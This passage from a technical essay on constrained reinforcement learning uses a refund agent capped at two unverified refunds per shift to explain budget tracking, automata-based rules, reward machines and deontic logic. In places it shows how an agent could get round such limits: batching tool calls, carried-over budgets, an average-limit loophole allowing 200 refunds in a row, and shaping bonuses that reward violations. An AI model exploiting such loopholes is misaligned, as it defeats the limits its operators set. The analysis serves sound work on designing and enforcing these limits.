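So the agent refuses low-value requests until the last one, then grants that one whatever its value if the refund is still unused. On 34.3% of such shifts (0.7³), all three requests are low-value, and the last customer gets a refund that the agent denied to two others with equally good claims.

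### Whether an allowance is there to be used

Organizations with expiring budgets behave in much the same way. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal procurement in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. They attribute this to agencies holding money back early because they are unsure what they will need, then rushing to spend what they didn't need on poor projects. In the 2013 working-paper version, they reported that year-end information technology projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to get a quality rating below the central value.

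The refund agent's last payment is worth making if 2 is the true benefit to the company after allowing for fraud. The limit is then a quota, and the agent uses it well. But the company may have meant the two refunds as a tolerance for failed checks and hoped the agent would seldom need them. The limit is the same in both cases, so the reward has to reflect the difference. If the reward left out an expected fraud loss of 3 on each unverified refund, the true values are 7 and −1. An agent with the corrected reward refuses low-value requests even at the end and leaves the refund unused on 34.3% of shifts.

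Another remedy is to let unused budget carry over. The one federal agency that could do this for information technology showed neither a year-end spike in spending nor a drop in quality, and in Liebman and Mahoney's model the gain from carrying funds over is up to 13%. Carryover is better suited to limits on money than to limits on risk. If a refund agent could carry over its unused allowance, it could issue ten unverified refunds in one evening after four shifts with none, which a limit per shift is supposed to prevent.

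*SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to any limit above zero when the aim is to avoid accidents. It argues that such a limit confuses what the designer wants with a setting that helps the algorithm learn, because the amount of violation an algorithm needs to make progress varies greatly between tasks. The argument is convincing for a car that must not crash, but it doesn't apply to the refund rule, where the company chose a limit of two because honest customers sometimes lose their receipts.

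### Agents that cannot see their total

The plan for three requests works only if the agent knows whether the refund is still available. If the agent sees each request and how many remain, but not what it has already paid, then a plan under which it might pay at two places in the queue could make it pay at both on the same shift. To guarantee the limit, it must reserve the refund for one fixed place and pay whichever request arrives there, which earns 4.4 instead of 7.256.

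*SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives a similar example with two states, ten steps and a cost limit of 5. The best plan is to stay in the costly state for five steps and then move to the other. An agent that sees only its current state cannot tell the fifth step from the second, so it has to guess when to leave. Adding the running cost to what the agent sees solves the problem but raises the number of states from 2 to 20. Mhamed and Gu then cap the recorded cost just above the limit, reasoning that the agent should act the same way however far over the limit it is. The cap leaves seven possible values for the cost, 0 to 5 and "over".

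Sootla and colleagues tested keeping the penalty but hiding the remaining budget from the policy. On the double pendulum, the policy became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and did its task considerably worse. On the simpler pendulum, hiding the budget made little difference. Every run there began near the same position, so the remaining budget was similar at the same step of each run. Likewise, testing a refund agent only on shifts that are much alike could fail to reveal that it has no access to its count.

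The simplest way to give a language model its budget is to write it into the text the model reads. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues did this at every turn in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), stating both the total budget and how much remained. Their agents wrote code to carry out requests in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with limits on steps, tool calls or generated text. Before further training, a 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of tasks within a 36-step budget, and a 4-billion-parameter model completed 19%. The larger model stayed within its limit on generated text in fewer than half of its runs.

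Training with penalties for overspending helped, but no method complied perfectly across every budget and setting. A reward of −1 for any run over budget generally gave the best compliance. However, its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method for each budget. A reward of zero for such runs reduced that gap to 3.3 points. The −1 penalty may have made the agents hesitate near the limit, because it makes a success over budget worse than a failure within budget.

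The larger model also learned to make more tool calls per step. After training with several of these penalties, it made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32, compared with about one after training on task success alone. Lamb and colleagues had encouraged this grouping in their instructions, and it saves steps as intended. An agent that grouped refunds in the same way would get around a limit that counts calls instead of orders.

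*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the method of Sootla and colleagues to text generation. A tracker records how much of a safety budget remains as the model writes, and a separately trained scoring model guides what comes next, so the language model needs no retraining.

### After the limit is broken

An agent can exceed the limit even with a sound plan, for example because a refund call that seemed to time out went through. A hard limit doesn't specify what the agent should do next. In Sootla and colleagues' method without discounting, every later step then carries the same penalty whatever the agent does. Mhamed and Gu's agent can no longer see how far over the limit it is. In both designs, a fourth unverified refund counts as no worse than a third.

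Overspending may stay fairly small even when the penalty doesn't grow with the excess. Lamb and colleagues measured the excess on runs that went over budget and found it comparatively small under both flat penalties, zero and −1.

An agent that goes over budget less often can still go over by more each time. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, for agents that learn from a record of earlier episodes without retraining. In Ant, a simulated task, A-Lag went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%. But when they went over, A-Lag did so by about 12 and Safe AD by about 6, so the excess averaged over all episodes was about 2.2 for both. In another task, HalfCheetah, A-Lag used less of the budget on average but exceeded it more often. A company with a rule of "at most two" should therefore count the shifts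 that go over and separately record by how much.

### When exact planning becomes too slow

Tracking a count up to two adds almost nothing to the planning problem, but tracking a running total of money can make it very large. McMahan and Zhu study anytime constraints, which require the running total to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. If costs are never negative, this is the same as a limit on the final total. It is stricter if the total can fall, as when a late receipt verifies an earlier refund and lowers the count of unverified ones. An anytime limit of two forbids a third refund while the first two are still unverified, even if a receipt is certain to arrive before the shift ends.

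Finding the best policy under such a limit is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and whole-number costs. The proof uses the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. An agent that knows the day's refund requests in advance and can pay out at most $500 faces the same problem, because each request has a value and an amount, and the agent either pays it or does not.

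With two or more limits, even finding a policy that complies can be NP-hard. This result covers limits that set minimum requirements, such as reaching a goal. If an agent can always refuse, and refusing uses none of its budget, it can comply by refusing every time, though that may not be a good policy.

The practical difficulty depends on how many different running totals the agent could reach. McMahan and Zhu show that planning time grows in proportion to this number. With *H* steps, *d* limits and costs written in *k* binary digits, it is at most *H*ᵈ · 2^((*k*+1)*d*). For a fixed number of limits, exact planning therefore stays manageable if the costs need few digits. Each further limit multiplies the possibilities:

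| Limits to track | Possible combinations of totals |
|---|---|
| Two unverified refunds | 3 |
| $500, in whole dollars | 501 |
| $500, in cents | 50,001 |
| Two unverified refunds and $500 in whole dollars | 1,503 |
| Both of these and a separate $500 limit on vouchers | 753,003 |

In McMahan and Zhu's tests, each step offered one item with a random decimal cost between 0 and 1, so nearly every selection of items had a different total cost. With only 15 steps, there were up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible totals, and exact planning took about a minute.

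Rounding the totals down to a coarse grid makes planning much faster. Planning for 100 steps took about 2 seconds when an overshoot of up to 10% was allowed, and at most 0.0008 seconds when up to 100% was allowed. An agent that must never overshoot can plan for a correspondingly smaller budget, but even a small cut can greatly reduce what it can do. For example, a $500 budget covers two refunds of $250, but a $499 budget covers only one. On the random test problems, the agent earned nearly as much with the smaller budget.

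*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids the overshoot by rounding rewards instead of costs. The augmented state holds the reward the agent still has to earn, and the algorithm finds the lowest-cost way to earn it. For a single limit, the algorithm finds in polynomial time a policy that stays within the limit and comes as close to the best reward as one likes. The method works for limits that hold on every run and for deterministic policies under a limit that holds on average.

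It does not extend to several limits at once or to a limit on the probability of a breach, because no efficient approximation exists for these in general. A rule that at most 5% of shifts may exceed the budget can be much harder to plan for than a rule that no shift may exceed it, even though the first rule looks less strict.

### Turning a total into thresholds for each step

Some recent methods avoid planning for every possible running total. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and blocks any action whose cost exceeds the result. In driving simulations, the method also lowers this threshold when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If every action stays within its threshold, the total stays within the budget. This requires a cost estimate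 before each action and a fallback action whose cost is always within the threshold.

Tomashevskiy tested this filter on four driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The average collision rate was 0.0822 for the driving policy alone and 0.0069 for the same policy with the filter. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from tracking the budget and how much from simply blocking risky actions.

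The method suits violations that build up in small amounts, such as driving too close to other cars. It works badly for counts. If the agent may make two more unverified refunds and has 50 requests to come, the threshold is 0.04, but each refund counts as 1. The filter would block every unverified refund until the last two requests, however strong the earlier claims were.

### Learning safe actions from records

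A company may also want to train an agent on records of past shifts, without letting it experiment on customers. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use such records to estimate the lowest average future cost after each action, ignoring reward. An action is permissible if that estimate is within the remaining budget. They then attach many budgets to each recorded step and train an ordinary algorithm on the enlarged data, so one policy can serve any budget.

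If outcomes are not random, subtracting each cost from the budget is enough. If they are random, that update can leave the agent with no permitted action. In the earlier example, an outage forces three refunds on half of all shifts, so a shift requires 1.5 refunds on average. A limit of two therefore looks achievable at the start, but the agent cannot stay within it after an outage.

Brahmanage and Kumar's update instead gives the agent whatever its new state requires plus the slack it had before. Without discounting, that is

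new budget = *V*\*(*s′*) + (δ − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)),

where δ is the current budget, *Q*\* is the lowest average future cost after the action and *V*\* is the same quantity from the new state. The slack here is 0.5. The budget becomes 3.5 after an outage and 0.5 on an ordinary shift, so the agent always has a permissible action. But the limit now holds only on average, since outage shifts have three refunds. It is also slightly too cautious, because 0.5 does not cover a single refund on an ordinary shift, when the average limit would allow one.

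Across 38 simulated tasks in three groups, the method's average costs were 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81 of the limit. In one task, where a robot has to press buttons, the average was 0.79 with a spread of ±2.10, so individual runs could still exceed the limit by a wide margin even though the average was below it. After training on ship movements in the Singapore Strait, the method completed 88% of voyages, compared with 73% for the next best method. Its rate of close encounters was 0.26, which was lower than the 0.30 for the human-steered ships in the data but higher than the next best method's 0.23.

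### Tasks without an end

A fixed total makes little sense for an agent that never stops, because once the agent has used up the budget, it must refuse forever. The budget has to renew itself, or the limit has to apply to the average over time. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, take the latter course. Their augmented state includes a running balance *z*, which rises when the agent exceeds its average limit and falls when it stays below. At each step the agent receives

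*r* + Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z′*),

where *z′* is the new balance. The function Φ is zero when *z* is zero or negative. Above zero, it rises slowly at first and then in a straight line. An agent with a small overrun pays little for adding to it, and one with a large overrun pays more, but the charge per step never exceeds a fixed bound. Over a run, these charges cancel out except for the last balance, so the agent's total is its ordinary reward minus Φ of that balance.

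Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation and the reward lost compared with the best policy both grow no faster than about √*T* over *T* steps. A run 100 times as long could therefore have ten times the total violation but a tenth of the violation per step. In a test of 32,000 steps, averaged over ten trials, total violation and lost reward both grew more slowly than the number of steps. One older method earned more than the best compliant policy, but its violations grew in proportion to the number of steps.

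This guarantee does not cap any single period. Because Φ is zero for negative balances, an agent with an average limit of two unverified refunds per shift could issue none for 100 shifts and then issue up to 200 in a row beyond that limit while Φ stayed at zero.

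## Writing a rule as an automaton

A remaining budget is enough to track a count or a running total, but it does not fit a rule about the order of steps or a permission that lapses after one use. A finite automaton can track all of these. It has a fixed set of states, starts in one of them and reads events one at a time. Each event moves it to a state that depends only on the current state and the event. Some states mean that the agent has kept the rule so far, and the rest mean that the agent has broken it.

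### The refund rule state by state

For "at most two unverified refunds per shift", the automaton has to distinguish only an unverified refund from everything else. Its states are the number of unverified refunds so far, plus one state for a broken rule:

| Current state | After an unverified refund | After any other event | Rule kept so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
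| 2 | Broken | 2 | Yes |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | No |

The automaton starts every shift in state 0. When the customer with the missing lamp writes in, the automaton is in state 1 on Monday and state 2 on Tuesday, so the same refund leads to state 2 on Monday and to "broken" on Tuesday. No event leads out of "broken", because later good conduct does not undo a third refund. A limit of *k* refunds needs *k* + 2 states, which are 0 to *k* and "broken".

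A rule that requires a manager's approval for each refund above $200 can be written with three states: no approval in hand, approval in hand, and broken. An approval moves the automaton from the first state to the second, and a large refund moves it back. A large refund with no approval in hand breaks the rule. If two approvals in a row should cover two refunds, the automaton needs more states.

When the rule forbids deleting a customer's record before that customer has confirmed, the automaton grows much faster, because it has to record which customers have confirmed. Ten customers give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A designer would do better to run ten three-state automata side by side, one per customer.

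### When two histories need different states

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s shows how many states a rule needs. Two histories need different states exactly when the rule allows some continuation after one and forbids it after the other.

With a limit of two unverified refunds, an agent that has made one can make another and still comply, but an agent that has made two cannot. The automaton therefore needs different states for these two histories. It also needs different states for histories with zero and one, because two more refunds would break the rule only in the second case. In general, with a limit of *k*, if one history has *i* refunds, where *i* is at most *k*, and another has more, then *k* − *i* further refunds bring the first exactly to the limit and push the second over it. The automaton therefore needs at least *k* + 2 states, one for each count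 from 0 to *k* and one for all violations. These are enough, because compliant histories with the same count get the same verdict on every continuation, and no continuation makes a violating history compliant.

More generally, the theorem shows that if the histories fall into finitely many such groups, an automaton with one state per group can express the rule. It is the smallest automaton that can, and any other of the same size that expresses the rule differs only in the names of its states. If there are infinitely many groups, no finite automaton can express the rule.

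### Why a moving window costs more

Engineers use moving windows for control software that can tolerate an occasional late calculation. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for checking such systems, describes an (*m*, *K*) constraint, under which at most *m* of any *K* consecutive runs of a task may miss their deadline.

Suppose the refund agent may issue at most two unverified refunds in any seven requests. To judge the next request, the automaton must record which of the last six led to an unverified refund. If the agent has complied so far, at most two did, so there are 22 possible patterns: one with no unverified refunds, six with one and 15 with two. Recording only the number of unverified refunds would not be enough, because when the agent regains its allowance depends on when it issued them.

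The automaton can use the same state for the pattern with no refunds and the pattern whose only refund was at the oldest of the last six requests. That refund is still in the window for the next request, but one more refund makes only two, and the old one then drops out. The Myhill–Nerode test separates the remaining 21 patterns, and "broken" brings the total back to 22 states, compared with four for the limit per shift.

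The number of patterns rises quickly with the length of the window. A limit of two refunds in any 50 requests gives 1,226 patterns. A limit of two in any eight hours, with time in whole minutes and at most one refund a minute, gives 114,961. An ordinary program could still enforce the second limit by storing the times of the last two refunds, and 17 bits are enough to record which pattern currently applies. The large number of patterns is a problem for planning and learning methods that have to work out a separate decision for every state.

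### Running the automaton beside an MDP

An automaton reads events such as "unverified refund", while an MDP has states and actions. A labeling function *L* connects them by naming the events in each step. With it, a designer can combine the two into a larger MDP, the product, whose states are pairs of an ordinary state *s* and an automaton state *q*. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give its transition probabilities, which in simplified form are

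*P*((*s′*, *q′*) | (*s*, *q*), *a*) = *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if *q′* = δ(*q*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and 0 otherwise,

where δ is the automaton's transition table.

Suppose the agent is looking at the lamp request and the automaton is in state 1. Whether the agent pays without checking or refuses, the next customer arrives with the usual probabilities, and the automaton adds no randomness. If the agent pays without checking, *L* labels the payment an unverified refund and the automaton moves to state 2. If the agent refuses, the automaton stays in state 1.

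Until the refund rule is broken, *q* is 2 minus the remaining budget, so the product is the augmented MDP from earlier sections, and the same planning and learning methods work on it. The construction also covers every other rule that a finite automaton can express. Combining rules multiplies their numbers of automaton states, so the limit per shift, the moving window and the one-off approval together have up to 4 × 22 × 3 = 264 combinations for each ordinary state, although the agent may never reach many of them.

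### Costs, rewards and restraining bolts

The product records whether the agent has kept the rule, but does not yet give it a reason to. Researchers have attached consequences to the automaton's states in several ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal-language constraint | One symbol per step, translated from the agent's state and action | A cost, and optionally a block on the action |
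| Reward machine | The set of events that occurred in the step | A reward, or a formula for calculating it |
| Restraining bolt | Facts about the world that the agent may be unable to see | Extra reward and the automaton's current state |

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) turns automaton states into costs for a constrained MDP. A designer describes the forbidden histories with a regular expression, a pattern notation that can express the same rules as finite automata. One forbidden pattern in the paper is dithering, which means moving left, right, left, right or the reverse.

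This gives two ways to write the refund rule. The automaton can charge 1 for every unverified refund, with a budget of 2, or charge 1 only for entering "broken", with a budget of 0. In a standard constrained MDP, the first version limits only the average number of unverified refunds per shift. The second is a strict limit, because costs are never negative, so they can average zero only if they are zero on practically every shift.

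Quint and colleagues tested whether it helps an agent to see the automaton's state. They trained simulated robots on 12 navigation tasks with a Lagrangian method, with and without this information. The informed robots accumulated less cost during training on 11 of the 12 tasks, and on six they also earned at least as much reward. The effect was weaker in the finished policies, with the informed robots doing better on both reward and violations in four tasks over the last 25 episodes. The automaton's state was the distance to the nearest hazard, divided into ten levels. The robots could already sense this distance, so the tests provide little evidence about rules that require memory.

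They also tried a strict version on Atari games. Before each move, the software looked up the automaton's next state, and if the move would break the rule, it took the agent's next-best choice instead. This filter prevented every violation while it was on. Agents that trained with the filter and then played without it gave mixed results. Under a rule against moving in the same direction four times in a row, violations in Breakout were 0.09 per 100 steps, compared with 13.6 for an agent trained without the rule. In Space Invaders, they were 14.6, compared with 10.9. An agent that has always had a filter may have learned to rely on it. Looking one step ahead was enough in all these tests because some permitted action was always available, but it would not be enough for the claim in the previous section that commits the agent to two later refunds.

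A reward machine attaches rewards to the automaton instead. In the main example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine has one state before the robot has the coffee and another after. Reaching the office in the second state earns a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. A reward machine for the refund example could use the four states in the table above, with a reward for each complaint settled and none after the rule is broken.

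Because the agent can read the machine, it can learn about several states from one experience. If it pays an unverified refund in state 0, it can also work out from the machine what the same payment would have led to in states 1 and 2. It can therefore learn the consequences of a third refund without issuing one. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that this method learned better than ordinary learning on the product in all their experiments. In one experiment, a simulated running robot earned a reward for each lap between two points. It completed about nine laps per run by the end of training with the method, but without it was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The gain was small and unreliable on another task, where the robot had to pass five points in a row and experience in one state taught it little about the others.

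A reward machine penalizes breaking a rule but does not prevent it. The bonuses that designers add to speed up learning can even reward a violation at first. In the coffee example, one such scheme gives the robot a reward of 0.9 or 1 when it steps on a decoration. Over a whole run, the bonuses do not change which policy is best, but they may mislead a robot that is still learning.

Restraining bolts are for cases where the rule depends on facts the agent cannot see. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, named them after the devices that limit droids in Star Wars. The bolt has its own sensors, runs the automaton, and passes the agent only the automaton's state and some extra reward. A refund agent with a bolt would know that it had issued two unverified refunds without seeing how the company decides what counts as verified.

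The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which adds operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. With *u* for an unverified refund, ○ for "next" and ◇ for "now or later", the refund rule is

¬◇(*u* ∧ ○◇(*u* ∧ ○◇*u*)),

which rules out a refund followed by another and then by a third. Software translates the formula into an automaton. Here the smallest one has the familiar four states, but in the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. LTLf also cannot express every rule that a finite automaton can. One example is that every second unverified refund must go to an auditor, which requires tracking whether the count is odd or even. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore also allow a richer logic, LDLf, that covers all such rules.

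In their tests, agents learned to clear the bricks in Breakout from left to right and to visit colored squares on a grid in a set order. Another agent controlled a simulated robot at a cocktail party. Its bolt required it to serve each guest one drink and one snack and never to give alcohol to minors, although the robot could not see the guests' ages or remember whom it had served. It learned to comply after about a minute of simulation. There were only two guests, in fixed seats, so the robot could presumably learn which seat should get no alcohol, but that would not help it at another party.

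De Giacomo and colleagues gave the agent enough time in every test to find a policy that met the rule, so the results show that agents can learn such rules but not how often they fail. The bolt does not guarantee compliance during or after training. Its rule may be impossible for the agent to follow, since the bolt's designer need not know what the agent can do. Proving that a finished policy complies would require modeling how the agent's actions affect the facts that the bolt reads.

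### What finite memory cannot express

Now suppose the agent's refunds may never outnumber the approvals it has received, with no cap on either number. An agent that has issued no refunds may issue five after receiving five approvals, but not after receiving only three. The same argument puts any two histories with different numbers of unused approvals in different groups, so there are infinitely many groups. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, no finite automaton can express the rule.

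Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting the agent's visits to a state as an example of what reward machines cannot do. They are right when the count has no limit. In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) go further and write that such methods cannot solve any problem that involves counting visits to a state. The four-state refund automaton is a counterexample, because it only has to count to three.

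A cap on the length of the run also removes the obstacle. If a shift has at most 50 events, the agent can hold at most 50 unused approvals, so 52 states are enough. But the automaton depends on the cap, so someone has to rebuild it when shifts get longer.

### Adding counters

Bester and colleagues give the machine one or more counters. At each event it can see its current state and whether each counter is zero, and it can add a fixed amount to a counter or subtract one from it. For the approval rule, one counter is enough:

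- an approval adds 1;
- a refund subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero;
- a refund when the counter is at zero breaks the rule.

This takes one working state and a "broken" state, however many approvals there are. The paper's example is a grid with letters on some squares. The agent has to visit the letter A until it turns into a B, then visit the B, and then visit C as many times as it visited A. The number of visits varies from run to run, and each number needs its own reward machine, while one counting automaton covers them all. On a similar task, training with the counting automaton took fewer steps than training with the set of reward machines. In another task, the agent had to collect all the mail, make one coffee for each item and deliver everything. The counting automaton needed only three working states and two counters for any amount of mail, while the reward machine grew with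 the amount.

The counting automaton gives a person a shorter description to write and check than a finite automaton does, but it does not by itself make the learning problem smaller. The agent still has to choose an action for every combination of ordinary state, machine state and counter values. In a run of 50 steps with two counters that each rise by at most 1 a step, there can be about 2,600 combinations of counter values. The counting automaton stores these in its counters instead of listing them as separate states, as a finite automaton would.

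Bester and colleagues note that a machine with two counters can simulate any computer program. By Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, no procedure can decide for every such machine whether it will ever reach a given state. For rules written this way, no general test can tell whether an agent could ever break the rule, whether any behavior satisfies it, or whether two versions of it mean the same thing. Simple searches can answer all of these questions for finite automata.

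A company can still check an actual shift. If the machine reads one event at every move, software can follow it through the log and give a verdict. But Bester and colleagues also allow moves that read no event, and a machine with such moves could run forever without giving one. Capping the number of moves makes every question decidable again, though the search may be very long. The theorem rules out only a method that can analyze every rule with two counters, and many useful ones are easy to analyze.

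### Adding a stack

Some rules depend on the order of earlier events as well as their number. For example, if an agent has changed a customer's address, canceled an invoice and reopened an order, a company may require it to undo the changes in reverse order. To handle such rules, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to the automaton. A stack is a list in which the automaton can read, add and remove items only at the top. Each change adds an item, and each undo step must match the top item, which the automaton then removes.

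A stack can do everything a single counter can, because a stack of identical items is a counter. Two counters can do more than a single stack can. But with a single stack, a general procedure can still determine whether the machine can reach "broken".

In their maze task, an agent has to find a treasure and return along the same path. The stack holds the moves the agent made on the way in. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, far too many for an agent to learn a separate action for each. But on the way back, only the top item matters, since it determines the next move. An agent that sees only the top item has five cases to consider: the four directions and an empty stack.

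Varricchione and colleagues compared agents on mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares. The agent that saw only the top of the stack learned all three. The agent that saw the whole stack learned only the smallest, as did one of the two agents with counters, and the other agent with counters learned none. To store a path in a counter, the machine has to encode it as one large number, which it builds by repeatedly adding small constants. This is slow, and the runs had a time limit, which may partly explain why the agents with counters did poorly. On the letter task from Bester and colleagues, which requires only a count, the best agent with a counter did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack.

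An agent that sees only the top of the stack may be able to comply with a rule but not plan well. Under the approval rule, the agent can see from the top of the stack whether it has any approvals left, so it can always comply by refusing when the stack is empty. But it cannot tell one remaining approval from ten, so it does not know whether to save them for more valuable requests. To test whether the top few items suffice, Varricchione and colleagues propose solving the full problem and then checking that states with the same top items have the same value and the same best actions. This requires capping the size of the stack and solving the large problem that the agent was meant to avoid.

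### Deciding which event occurred

All of these machines process events exactly, but a separate labeling function determines which events occurred. The designer of that function therefore has to settle the questions that the refund rule's wording left open, such as how to count a call that times out. A reward machine reads the set of events in each step, and a set doesn't record how many times an event occurred, so two unverified refunds in one call count as one unless the designer adds a separate event for two.

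Designers usually write the labeling function by hand for each task. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that this takes expert knowledge and makes reward machines awkward to use with standard training environments. In their version, each transition has a condition on the raw state. A refund machine could take a transition when "amount paid is above zero and receipt checked is 0", with no separate function to name that event. They report the same results as existing reward-machine methods. The state must already contain the relevant facts, so this approach does not help a company whose records leave out whether anyone checked the receipt, or whose agent has to judge a photo of one.

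Where a sensor or another model supplies the labels, some will be wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. A sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it reports coffee, the chance that there really is some is only

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 65%,

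because the few true reports compete with false ones from 106 empty squares. Similarly, if 2% of refunds are unverified and a classifier is right 99% of the time, a refund that it flags as unverified really is unverified about 67% of the time.

Labeling errors build up in the automaton. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) warns that an agent's estimate of the machine's state can quickly diverge from the true one. If the refund agent makes 50 payments in a shift and each label has an independent 1% chance of error, about 39% of shifts will have at least one wrong label. A missed refund leaves the automaton's count too low, so the agent may issue one too many. If another payment is mislabeled as a refund, the count is too high and the agent may refuse a refund that the rule allows. Since the refund automaton never returns to an earlier state, an error normally lasts until the shift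 ends. In the moving-window version, it lasts only until the mislabeled request leaves the window.

One remedy is to track a probability for each automaton state instead of a single state. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) does this for tasks in which a language model writes the reward machine and a model that can interpret images supplies the labels. After each label, the software updates the probabilities using the labeler's estimated error rates and facts about the task. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it opens, a false report of an open drawer cannot move the machine ahead while the drawer is locked. In all three test settings, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained with other image-based rewards. However, estimating the error rates required a set of runs with correct labels.

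When the agent has to rely on probabilities, a strict limit raises the same threshold problem as an absolute prohibition. Suppose the agent has made two payments and the classifier flagged neither, but there is a tiny chance that both were unverified. If the agent must be certain of staying within its limit, it can issue no more unverified refunds that shift. Otherwise, someone has to choose a threshold for the acceptable probability of exceeding the limit.

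The calculation is also valid only if errors at different steps are independent, which both methods assume. A fraudster with a convincing forged receipt can get the same wrong label every time. The software would treat ten such refunds as separate, unlikely mistakes and calculate that the agent was almost certainly within its limit.

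## Duties created by broken rules and by promises

The refund automaton treats every history with a third unverified refund alike, but a company would care whether the agent then told the fraud team or carried on as before. An agent can take on a new duty by breaking a rule or, without breaking one, by promising a customer something.

### Allowed, tolerated or priced

"At most two unverified refunds per shift" has at least three readings, and software that only counts to two treats them all alike.

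| Reading | Is the first unverified refund wrong? | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | No | Nothing, except that one refund is left |
| Tolerance | Yes, but the company overlooks it | The agent should still put things right, for example by asking for the receipt later |
| Price | No, if the agent bears the charge | A charge, such as 3 points off the agent's reward |

When an act only loses the agent points, the agent decides whether the act is worth the loss. If the designer subtracts 5 points for a third refund and the refund is worth 10, the agent issues the refund. The multiplier in a Lagrangian method works this way, and so does a finite penalty that the designer meant as a ban.

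The logician Alan Ross Anderson tried to define "*p* is obligatory" as "necessarily, if *p* is false, there is liability to a sanction", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains. Taken literally, this definition loses the distinctions in the table. A tolerated breach would count as permitted because it brings no sanction, and if a charge is a sanction, every act that carries a charge would count as forbidden. One can read "sanction" more loosely as "some demand has been violated", but then the definition of obligation seems to rely on the idea of obligation. A designer who cares about these distinctions has to record violations separately from any penalties.

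### Chisholm's paradox

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only if someone has broken, or will break, another duty. One example is the duty to pay a fine if you return a library book late. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such duties are surprisingly hard to express in logic. His example has four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
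3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The refund agent's case has the same form. The agent ought not to pay a third unverified refund. If it does not pay one, it ought not to report a breach, but if it does pay one, it ought to report the breach. The agent does pay a third unverified refund.

The four statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, cannot preserve both features. It writes O*p* for "it ought to be that *p*", which is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, meaning every way things could go that meets all the demands. There is always at least one such world, so O*p* and O¬*p* cannot both be true. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them", statement 1 is O*g* and statement 4 is ¬*g*. The other two can be translated in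 several ways:

| Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Both O*t* and O¬*t* follow |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Statement 3 follows from statement 1 |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Statement 2 follows from statement 4 |

In the first row, statements 1 and 2 imply O*t*, while statements 3 and 4 imply O¬*t*, a contradiction. In the second row, Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any statement that begins "if Jones does not go" is trivially true in those worlds. That includes "if Jones does not go, he tells them", so the translation gives Jones no guidance once he has stayed at home. In the third row, Jones does not go, so any statement that begins "if Jones goes" is true.

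Allowing duties to conflict does not solve the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that in logics of this type, a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. The first translation also produces the "pragmatic oddity", in which the refund agent would have a duty both to refuse the third refund and to report having paid it.

Standard deontic logic uses only worlds where nobody breaks a duty, so it cannot rank the options that remain after a breach. Most logicians therefore add a separate symbol for conditional duties, but they disagree about what follows from one. Some let the facts trigger it, so Jones ought not to tell because he does not go. Others let another duty trigger it, so Jones ought to tell because he ought to go. Accepting both principles without limits brings the contradiction back.

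Those who base actual duties on the facts usually say that the duty to tell only describes an ideal situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this against a harsher example from James Forrester, in which a man who is going to kill his mother ought at least to kill her gently. It is hard to accept that the man's duty not to kill her becomes only an ideal because he is going to kill her.

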